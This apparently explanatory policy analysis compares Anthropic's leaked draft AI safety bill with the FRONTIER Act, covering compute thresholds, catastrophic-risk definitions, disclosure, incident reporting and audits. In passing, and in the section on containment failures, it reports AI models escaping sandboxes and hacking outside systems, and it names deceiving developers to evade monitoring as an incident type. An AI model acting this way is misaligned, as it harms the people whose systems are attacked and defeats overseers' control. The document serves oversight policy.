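# Anthropic's draft AI safety bill compared with the bipartisan FRONTIER Act

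## What are the two bills, and how did they come to be compared?

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill and the FRONTIER Act are proposed US federal laws on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence, and neither has been enacted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prepared the first and gave it privately to a few congressional offices. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the second in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026.

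The public comparison began on 16 October 2026, when the news outlet Politico published Anthropic's draft. Over the next four days, advocates of AI safety regulation complained that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes both complaints but qualifies the second with "arguably". The two complaints need to be tested separately, because a bill can be weaker than the FRONTIER Act and still add to current law.

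### Drafts, bills and rules

A discussion draft is a text that its drafters circulate for comment before anyone introduces it. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that such a draft is meant to start a conversation and draw feedback, and that nobody expects it to become law as written. Anyone can prepare one, including companies and advocacy groups, but only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then receives a number and goes to committee. Anthropic's draft has no number. The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees, first Energy and Commerce and then Science, Space, and Technology. Despite its name, it is still a bill, and both chambers would have to pass it before it could go to the president for signature.

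Both proposals put the Department of Commerce, the cabinet department for trade and industry, in charge. The department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office that works on AI standards and testing. It also administers export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. How much an AI law achieved would depend partly on how seriously the department took the job. Bullock was unsure about that in July, noting that the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

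Congress often writes a statute in general terms and leaves the details to an agency. Rulemaking is the agency's power to set those details through binding rules, and to change the rules later without a new act of Congress. Normally the agency must publish a proposed rule and invite public comment before the rule takes effect. As an example of what happens without this power, Bullock cites California, which requires AI companies to publish a document on how they handle catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a cursory one, and the state has no realistic way under the law to demand better. An agency with rulemaking power could set a minimum standard for such documents.

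Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. It matters here because three states have already legislated on frontier AI, a loose name for the most capable general-purpose models:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework (how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks) and a report on each new model, and to tell the authorities about critical safety incidents such as the theft of a model.
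- New York's RAISE Act contains substantially the same transparency duties, and gives the state's Department of Financial Services some rulemaking power.
- Illinois's SB 315 repeats those duties and adds audits by outside auditors, whom the AI company chooses and pays.

Both federal proposals would displace much of what these laws do, so supporters and critics need to consider what the country would get in exchange.

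### From the June draft to the October disclosure

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that preempted state AI laws. According to Bullock, Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software alarmed officials in Washington. The two released a discussion draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it ran to 269 pages. It covered schools and labor-market data as well as catastrophic risk. For three years it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

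That clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake." Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, largely because it gave a federal agency broad rulemaking power, but he opposed passing it without narrower preemption.

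Anthropic set out its own position within the week, in a proposal that Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) dates to 10 June. In the proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to make the largest developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of research that could speed up the other three. Outside evaluators would review the results. Anthropic also said that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but it did not settle on one. Its options ranged from an agency that could impose restrictions itself to one that could only sue for them. Anthropic was firmer on state laws, saying that Congress should leave them alone unless lawmakers enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the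 framework. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which, Quartz (2026) reported, he called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI." The framework and the essay largely explain why the October draft disappointed people who had taken the company at its word.

Two days later, on 12 June, the government used existing export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Bullock writes, the company had to withdraw the model from the public. He takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but he thinks the improvised method, which gave the company no due process, was a reason to legislate.

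The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It took up only the part of the June draft on oversight of frontier developers. Three Republicans (Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) sponsored it. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin cited an incident that week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" and a first step.

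The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places more duties on larger developers. Large developers would have to publish a frontier AI framework, meaning written protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*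 (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make the rules and license the IVOs. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it by emergency order, without first asking a court. States could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

Safety groups also had reservations about this bill. Carson's group, ARI, titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill that critics compared with Anthropic's in October was therefore a compromise that some in the same movement still wanted to strengthen.

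Anthropic, meanwhile, was drafting a bill from its June framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, later said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the company shared its draft with a few offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, writes that Anthropic was offering the draft as late as September. Politico obtained the confidential text and published it on Friday 16 October.

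The draft has many of the same parts as the FRONTIER Act, according to press accounts and the clauses they quote. Independent evaluators would examine the companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no license, and Hashim reports that they could certify themselves. Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal court to block it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Hashim reports that the department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. But he thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its security requirements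 for AI companies and its handling of both models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

The bills can be compared because both rely on the Commerce Department and outside assessors, use a harm threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and would displace the core of the same three state laws. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, took comments for seven weeks and then introduced a revised and much shorter bill, whereas Anthropic's text became public before any such revision. Cimino says Anthropic's text leaves out some of what the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz doesn't accept this as an excuse, arguing that lawmakers will take a bill a company circulates as what the company is asking for.

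### The critics and the company

Shakeel Hashim, who covers AI policy for Transformer, makes the fullest case in the press in his article of 19 October. He argues, in part, that the FRONTIER Act dates from July, when AI safety had much less political weight, and that a new proposal should have been stronger after a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems and public warnings from AI company employees.

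Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, focused on the evaluators. He said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He had made almost the same point in July about the Illinois law, which he otherwise admired, so he does not seem to have invented the objection for Anthropic. He does not oppose preemption as such, and had written that trading state laws on catastrophic risk for robust federal equivalents would be a "very reasonable compromise."

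The complaint about present law comes mainly from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He argues that the draft would probably make it harder than it is today for a court to block or restrict a frontier model, because it would also prevent states from acting. His claim depends on how several bodies of law fit together, so it is much harder to check than Bullock's.

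Nat Purser works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. She was concerned that the draft would freeze the rules in place. She told Transformer that if Congress is going to preempt many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, published a first critique on 17 October and a second three days later. He goes further than the others on motive, contending that Anthropic worries more that the government will enforce rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce rules against anyone. Hashim quotes this approvingly and connects it to how the executive branch has treated the company. The claim may be right, but a bill's wording is poor evidence of why somebody wrote it, and the provisions can be judged without knowing the motive.

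All five want stronger regulation of frontier AI. Several of their comments first appeared as short social media posts within days of the disclosure, but the anger came from people whose goals Anthropic says it shares. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, long seen as the safety-minded one among the leading AI developers, as on the defensive. Cimino, rather than Amodei, replied for the company in a statement that Mowshowitz called the closest thing to an official response so far. Cimino agreed that parts of the draft could be better and said its language on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change.

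## Which companies, models and harms does each bill cover?

The FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model, meaning a model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can count these operations, and the total serves as a proxy for a model's capabilities, one that the research group Epoch AI calls useful.

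### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The bill then sorts these developers by revenue and by what they spend on AI development, both measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
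| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an IVO to judge whether precautions are adequate |

Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. In the bill text on Trahan's website, revenue means the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates from any business, including those unrelated to AI. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. The tests apply again on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could move up a tier in any month.

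A developer has to meet both tests to enter a tier, which leaves a gap for developers with little revenue. A laboratory funded by investors, with nothing to sell yet, could spend $12 billion in three years on a model far above 10^26 operations and still stay in the lowest tier, because its revenue is under $50 million. It would have to publish a report on the model but would not need a framework, audit or IVO. The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against it, because that power covers every frontier developer.

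### Developers and models in Anthropic's draft

Much less is public about whom Anthropic's draft would cover. A clause that Hashim quotes refers to "the frontier developer", and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes evaluators examining a lab and its frontier models. Neither includes the bill's definitions of those terms.

An Anthropic spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said the draft "represents" the proposals in the June framework, so the framework is the closest guide to what the draft covers. Anthropic recommended there that the rules cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A covered developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The laboratory with no revenue would be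 covered in full because meeting the spending test is enough. A company that trained a very large model but met neither financial test would not be covered, whereas the FRONTIER Act would put it in the lowest tier.

The draft may not include these numbers. Cimino says it leaves out some of what Anthropic wants, so the two bills' coverage can't be compared until the draft's definitions are available.

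### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the FRONTIER Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", though the definition sets no minimum probability. It can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, so even an unreleased model can pose a catastrophic risk. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be the only cause.

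The harm itself must pass the mark of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in property damage. Property can be intangible, such as software or trade secrets, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. All of this must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
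- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight or intervention.
- It evades the control of its developer or of a user.

When Houchin helped introduce the bill, she cited an AI system that broke out of its testing environment in July. That escape would therefore have posed a catastrophic risk only if mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss were a foreseeable result. However, a loss of control does count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer would have to report regardless of the damage.

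The definition also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside AI models of this kind. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would presumably include military operations, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce must find an *imminent* catastrophic risk, defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because only a risk has to be present, the definition can be met before anyone has been hurt or has even planned an attack. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, and that its safeguards have just failed. On a broad reading, the risk is already present. On a narrow one, the Secretary would need some sign that an attack was coming. Rep. Trahan's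 office gives some support to the narrow reading by writing in its summary that an order must end once the risk "has passed", which suggests a temporary emergency. The definition doesn't settle the question, so a court would probably have to.

### Harms covered by one text and not the other

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could seek a blocking order only if a model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon that the model created or released, the model's escape from its developer's control, or a cyberattack. These criteria are known from press accounts of Politico's report.

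Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but lists fewer harms. If a model gave a terrorist group otherwise unavailable instructions for making and spreading a nerve agent, the FRONTIER Act would apply because it lists chemical weapons, but none of the three reported triggers in Anthropic's draft would apply. The same is true of help with a radiological or nuclear weapon.

The FRONTIER Act could also cover some fraud that Anthropic's draft does not. For example, an AI agent that a company left to run its sales unsupervised might cheat customers out of $2 billion. If a person did this, it would be theft by false pretense, which the FRONTIER Act expressly includes. A court would still have to accept that the whole fraud was a single "incident", a term the bill does not define. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would seem to have no grounds to seek a blocking order, because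 the agent has not hacked anyone or escaped its developer's control.

Anthropic's draft might cover some cyberattacks directed by people that the FRONTIER Act would not. For example, criminals could use widely known tools and steer a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network. The FRONTIER Act covers a model's cyberattack only if there is no meaningful human oversight or the model also gave help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available. Press accounts mention no such limit in Anthropic's draft. This example is less certain than the other two because a journalist's summary could easily have left out a qualification in the draft.

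Anthropic's draft deals in some way with automated AI research, one of the four dangers in the June framework, but the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention it. Automated research is not among the draft's reported triggers for blocking, so whatever the draft requires on it probably works through other duties.

The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft may matter more than any of these examples. Neither TechSpot nor Tech Times UK reports a definition. If the draft has none, a court would likely read the word in its ordinary sense, "about to happen". That would be a stricter test than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending", at least if that phrase is read broadly, and it would make a model harder to stop under Anthropic's draft even though the two bills use the same casualty figures.

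### Would the compute threshold catch the most capable models?

A threshold of 10^26 operations is useful only if dangerous models are above it, and some may not be. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

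The FRONTIER Act counts the operations used in the original training run, any later fine-tuning, and any reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. If a model took 7 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, so the Act would cover it.

Even under this broad way of counting, the Claude models still do not seem to be covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's figure already includes reinforcement learning. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

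The FRONTIER Act would probably still cover Anthropic. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above it. If he is right, the Act would still cover the model whose hacking ability helped persuade Trahan to negotiate. He guesses that several versions of Opus, the tier below, are under the threshold. These are an outsider's estimates, and Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

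Very little of the Act would apply to models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. Anthropic would not have to cover them in its framework or publish the report the Act requires when it released such a model. The Secretary could not use an emergency order against them. A plot to spread a deadly virus with help from one of these models would not count as a catastrophic risk, because the definition requires a frontier model. A company that had never trained a model above that threshold would have no duties under the Act, however capable its models were.

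A capable model could also stay under the threshold through distillation, a common technique in which developers use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one. The bill's count covers the computing used to train and modify a model, but it does not mention the computing a larger model uses to produce that material. The smaller model could therefore gain much of the larger one's ability without its total including the computing used for the larger one.

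The compute count may also cover companies that Congress had little reason to worry about. It includes the original training run, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's 10^26-operation model could arguably become a frontier developer, though only in the lowest tier.

Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not to lower them. It requires a review at least every two years of whether an increase is warranted. It also directs the Under Secretary to aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build an equally capable model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold from 10^26.

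The drafters may have had the opposite problem in mind. Epoch AI projects that as computing gets cheaper, more and more models will pass any fixed threshold, so regulators will have to either oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold. That reasonable concern justifies a power to raise the threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving out a power to lower it, because both problems can occur at once. A regulator might oversee dozens of harmless models above the threshold while a dangerous one is just below it.

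How soon this becomes serious depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require. backslashN thinks capable models may already be within reach of developers whose computing nobody monitors. Nesov is less worried for now. He supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are roughly three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26. But the FRONTIER Act covers only models *above* 10^26, so by his numbers a new model as capable as Fable 5 would be right at the threshold, and another modest gain in efficiency would put it outside the Act's coverage.

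Anthropic warned in its June framework that the computing needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. Such a threshold would need a reliable measurement. Kaplan's article discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs use it to set limits on their own progress. But it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a law based on loss alone would miss some of what makes a model dangerous. A simpler fix would be to let the Under Secretary both raise and lower the compute threshold.

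### The dispute over 50 people and $1 billion

The casualty and damage figures drew some of the most widely shared criticism of Anthropic's draft. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage "isn't really a problem." Tech Times UK reported that critics accused the company of letting tech firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable.

The test concerns the harm a model *could* cause, so these complaints partly misread it. Even an attack that hurt nobody could justify action by Commerce if it showed that the same model could do far worse. The figures do matter when a model's plausible worst case is serious but limited, such as an attack that would shut down one city's hospitals and kill 30 people. They also matter for proof, because it is harder to show that a model might kill more than 50 people than that it might kill five.

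Cimino replied that the threshold came directly from California law and did not absolve companies of liability. The figures do come from California's definition, which, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. But he also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible.

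Mowshowitz considers the complaints valid but says they were just as valid before Anthropic's draft appeared. He says the figures were always a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He thinks the political balance has since shifted, and that incidents such as one involving the AI company Hugging Face now provide worked examples. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, saw this as a mistake. This supports the complaints about the figures only weakly, because a law can miss an incident for many reasons.

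Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, so it is no weaker on this point. If the figures are too high, both bills need the same amendment. Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could change them, because the regulator's power to adjust thresholds does not cover either figure.

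## What must developers disclose, report and secure?

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act sets out most of what a covered company would have to publish or tell the government, and the penalties for failing to do so.

### The published framework

A large developer would have to publish its framework within a year of the Act's passage, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The framework must apply to all the company's frontier models and explain how the company:

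- sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally
- brings in a third party to assess the risks and the precautions
- protects unpublished model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, from tampering or theft
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
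- makes sure that its own staff follow the framework.

The company chooses its own thresholds, so it could try to publish a framework that promises very little. Section 3 directs the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for each of these items within 180 days. California's law has no minimum requirements of this kind. The Act also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, which would give companies a reason to promise less if there were no minimum requirements.

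Companies would have to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days after making a significant change. A company could therefore relax a safeguard to release a model and not explain the change publicly until after the release.

### Reports on new models

A developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Most importantly, the report would list the catastrophic-risk assessments the company carried out under its framework, their results and the extent of any third party's involvement. It would also include routine details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company.

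This works poorly for the lowest tier, whose developers don't need a framework and so may have no assessments "pursuant to" one. The investor-funded laboratory with $12 billion in spending and no revenue could apparently satisfy the Act with a report containing almost nothing about danger.

The duty also begins only when a company makes a model available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report. If it released the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it could send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publication until a more open release.

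Developers could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, their methods of preventing risk, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have to describe and justify each redaction and keep the removed material for five years. They would also have to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so the government might learn much more than the public.

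### Incidents and internal use

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
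- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the second requires harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also report it within 24 hours to a law enforcement agency rather than to Commerce.

Members of the public could report incidents confidentially through the same channel. Employees presumably could too, although the summary by Rep. Trahan's office lists no protection for whistleblowers. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose which reports from the public to review. Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly account of the incidents, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. Section 4 does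 not require developers to tell the public or the victims about an incident.

The Act deals with unreleased models mainly through confidential summaries, which fill part of the gap that the transparency reports leave. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary accepts, a large developer would have to send Commerce a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The Act doesn't list what a summary must contain. The Under Secretary could regulate its format, but without such rules a company could try to submit a short summary that offers assurances and little detail.

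### Registration and penalties

Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee each year before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held company would have to list anyone who owns at least 5% or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, which few shareholders reach. This is much closer to a register than to a license, because section 4 gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays. Operating without a current statement carries its own penalty of $10,000 a day.

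Other violations of section 4 carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. A developer that concealed an incident for 30 days past the deadline could owe up to $30 million, which is 0.15% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The US Attorney General could sue for the penalty and ask a court to order compliance.

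State attorneys general could do the same if they opted in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries. They could sue even if the federal government did not, but would normally have to notify it first. If the US Attorney General sued first, a state could not sue over the same violation while that case was pending. If the state sued first and the US Attorney General followed, the state's case would pause.

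### The corresponding duties in Anthropic's draft

Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk. She gives no deadline for developers. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino says common federal standards make sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents. The draft therefore probably contains duties of both kinds. The June framework suggests what they might be, though the details remain uncertain.

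Anthropic's June recommendations are weaker than the FRONTIER Act on reporting incidents and new models. They would give a developer 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as the Act allows. They would count a loss of control as an incident only if it caused death or bodily injury, a condition the Act doesn't have. They would require a report on a new model, which Anthropic calls a system card, only if the developer released the model for general access and it was materially more capable than earlier models or had materially weaker safeguards. The Act requires a report on every new frontier model, including those sold only to selected customers.

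The public would learn more about a company's overall risk under Anthropic's June recommendations than under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, covering the models they serve to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Most of the reasoning would have to be public, so that an outsider could reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the company's information. The FRONTIER Act would require summaries of internal risk every three months, but only officials would see them. The Act's version is probably more useful to a regulator because it is more frequent, but independent researchers would get much more from Anthropic's.

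Anthropic also recommended that each company name the officer responsible for its safety framework and certify annually that it had followed the framework. Developers could not knowingly mislead anyone about their compliance, evaluations or required disclosures. The comparable ban in section 4 of the FRONTIER Act covers only transparency reports. Employees would get anonymous channels for raising concerns and protection from retaliation.

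The June framework gives no dollar figure for fines but says they should rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. That could deter a very rich company better than a fixed cap of $1 million a day. The June framework lists fines for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework, failing to report incidents and misrepresenting compliance, but not for breaking the safety framework, which the FRONTIER Act would punish directly. The penalties in the draft itself are not established.

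### Security at AI companies

Hashim does not quote the security provisions he considers an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, so the June framework is again the best indication of what they may contain.

There, Anthropic recommended that developers maintain a security program for the whole environment in which they build AI. It would cover model weights, the computers that train and run models, the access given to trusted partners, and internal development processes. It would have to protect against threats from employees as well as outsiders. Developers would regularly run penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and would tell the government what kinds of problems they found and whether they had fixed them. Outside evaluators with sensitive access to models would need strong security of their own.

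The recommendations would also give developers channels for reporting distillation attacks to the government and to one another. In these attacks, someone trains a model on the outputs of a company's model without permission.

The FRONTIER Act's security requirements are narrower. A large developer must describe in its framework how it secures unpublished weights, and then do what it describes. The Under Secretary can set a minimum standard. Any frontier developer must report unauthorized access to its weights. But the Act does not expressly require penetration tests. It also does not expressly require developers to protect trade secrets about training methods, which could help a rival build a similar model without stealing any weights.

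If the draft follows the June recommendations, Hashim is right to call this an improvement, but its value would still depend on who decides whether a program is good enough. Anthropic's phrase "scaled to the consequences of compromise" is sensible, but a company and a regulator could disagree widely about what it requires. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary settle such disagreements in advance for the security of weights. It is unclear whether Anthropic's draft gives any agency that power over security.

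### Models that escape containment

Developers often test models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. In a containment failure, the model escapes the sandbox. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes several cases in 2026 in which unreleased models escaped, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also broken into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. Trahan called for hearings after Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models. "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," she said, according to CFO Dive.

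Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's clearest duty after such an escape would be to report it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post whose author says they are not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox. The wording gives this reading some support, because the Act excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it but makes no similar exception for loss of control. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, and a developer that shut down an escaped model within minutes could argue that it had never lost control. The Under Secretary should settle this early, since companies might otherwise not report the near misses that regulators could learn most from.

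The Act also requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company would respond to a loss of control. It does not specifically require the company to test its sandboxes or show that it could shut down an escaped model.

Hashim does not describe the draft's provisions on containment failure either, and the June framework is a poor guide to them. Anthropic wrote the framework's definition of a critical safety incident before the summer's best-known incidents. Under that definition, the Hugging Face breach would not have counted as a loss of control unless someone had been physically hurt, though it might have qualified as deception. Either the draft goes further than the framework or Hashim is crediting it with something other than reporting. Cimino mentioned "a lab's capacity to shut down a model" as an area where states should keep a role, but that doesn't show what the draft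 would require.

### AI that automates AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to write code, run experiments and develop the next generation of models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that this could worsen the other three dangers in the June framework. If models improved much faster, a safety test could be out of date before anyone acted on it, and staff might not understand the systems their AI had built. Hashim notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might arrive in 2027.

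The FRONTIER Act has no duty aimed at automated research. Its summaries of internal risk would help somewhat, because companies automate research with models they use internally. But a summary has to cover only catastrophic risks as the Act defines them. A company whose AI did most of its research could truthfully report that it foresaw no mass-casualty incident, and Commerce might never learn how fast the research was moving or how much of it people still checked.

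Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would publish their assessment of this danger in their six-monthly risk reports and describe their precautions. It is not established how the draft itself handles the danger. A duty to publish an assessment would be a substantive addition to the FRONTIER Act, though it would not require developers to slow down.

ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a separate proposal from Carson's group, would require more of developers. They would make confidential disclosures to the federal government every quarter, centered on figures an auditor could check, and would report on the state of human oversight. They would also have to report any material change within four business days. This schedule suits the problem better than a report every six months, because the main worry is that research could speed up between reports. Anthropic partly agrees, saying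 that risk reports may need to be more frequent if progress accelerates.

The table compares the two bills' provisions. "June" marks a recommendation from Anthropic's June framework that may not be in its draft.

| Duty | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one that meets federal minimum requirements | Not established. June: publish, follow and certify compliance yearly |
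| Report on a new model | Every frontier developer, before or at release | Not established. June: only for general release of more capable or less protected models |
| Incident reports | 72 hours to Commerce; 24 hours to law enforcement if life is at risk | Deadline for developers not established. June: 15 days |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months by default | Not established. June: included in public reports every six months |
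| Registration | Large developers, yearly | Not established |
| Company security | Framework must cover weights; developers report unauthorized access | Has provisions; details not established. June: full security program and penetration tests |
| Containment failure | Developers report any loss of control; framework covers response | Has provisions; details not established |
| Automated AI research | No specific duty | Has provisions; details not established. June: assess and publish the risk |
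| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration | Not established. June: rise with revenue and repeated violations |

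## Who would evaluate the developers, and who would oversee the evaluators?

Most of the duties described so far rely on a company's own account of its risks, and both bills would have outsiders check that account. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also undergo continuing assessment by an IVO. If a company promised in its framework to test each model once a year for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor would check that the tests took place, and the IVO would assess whether once a year is often enough.

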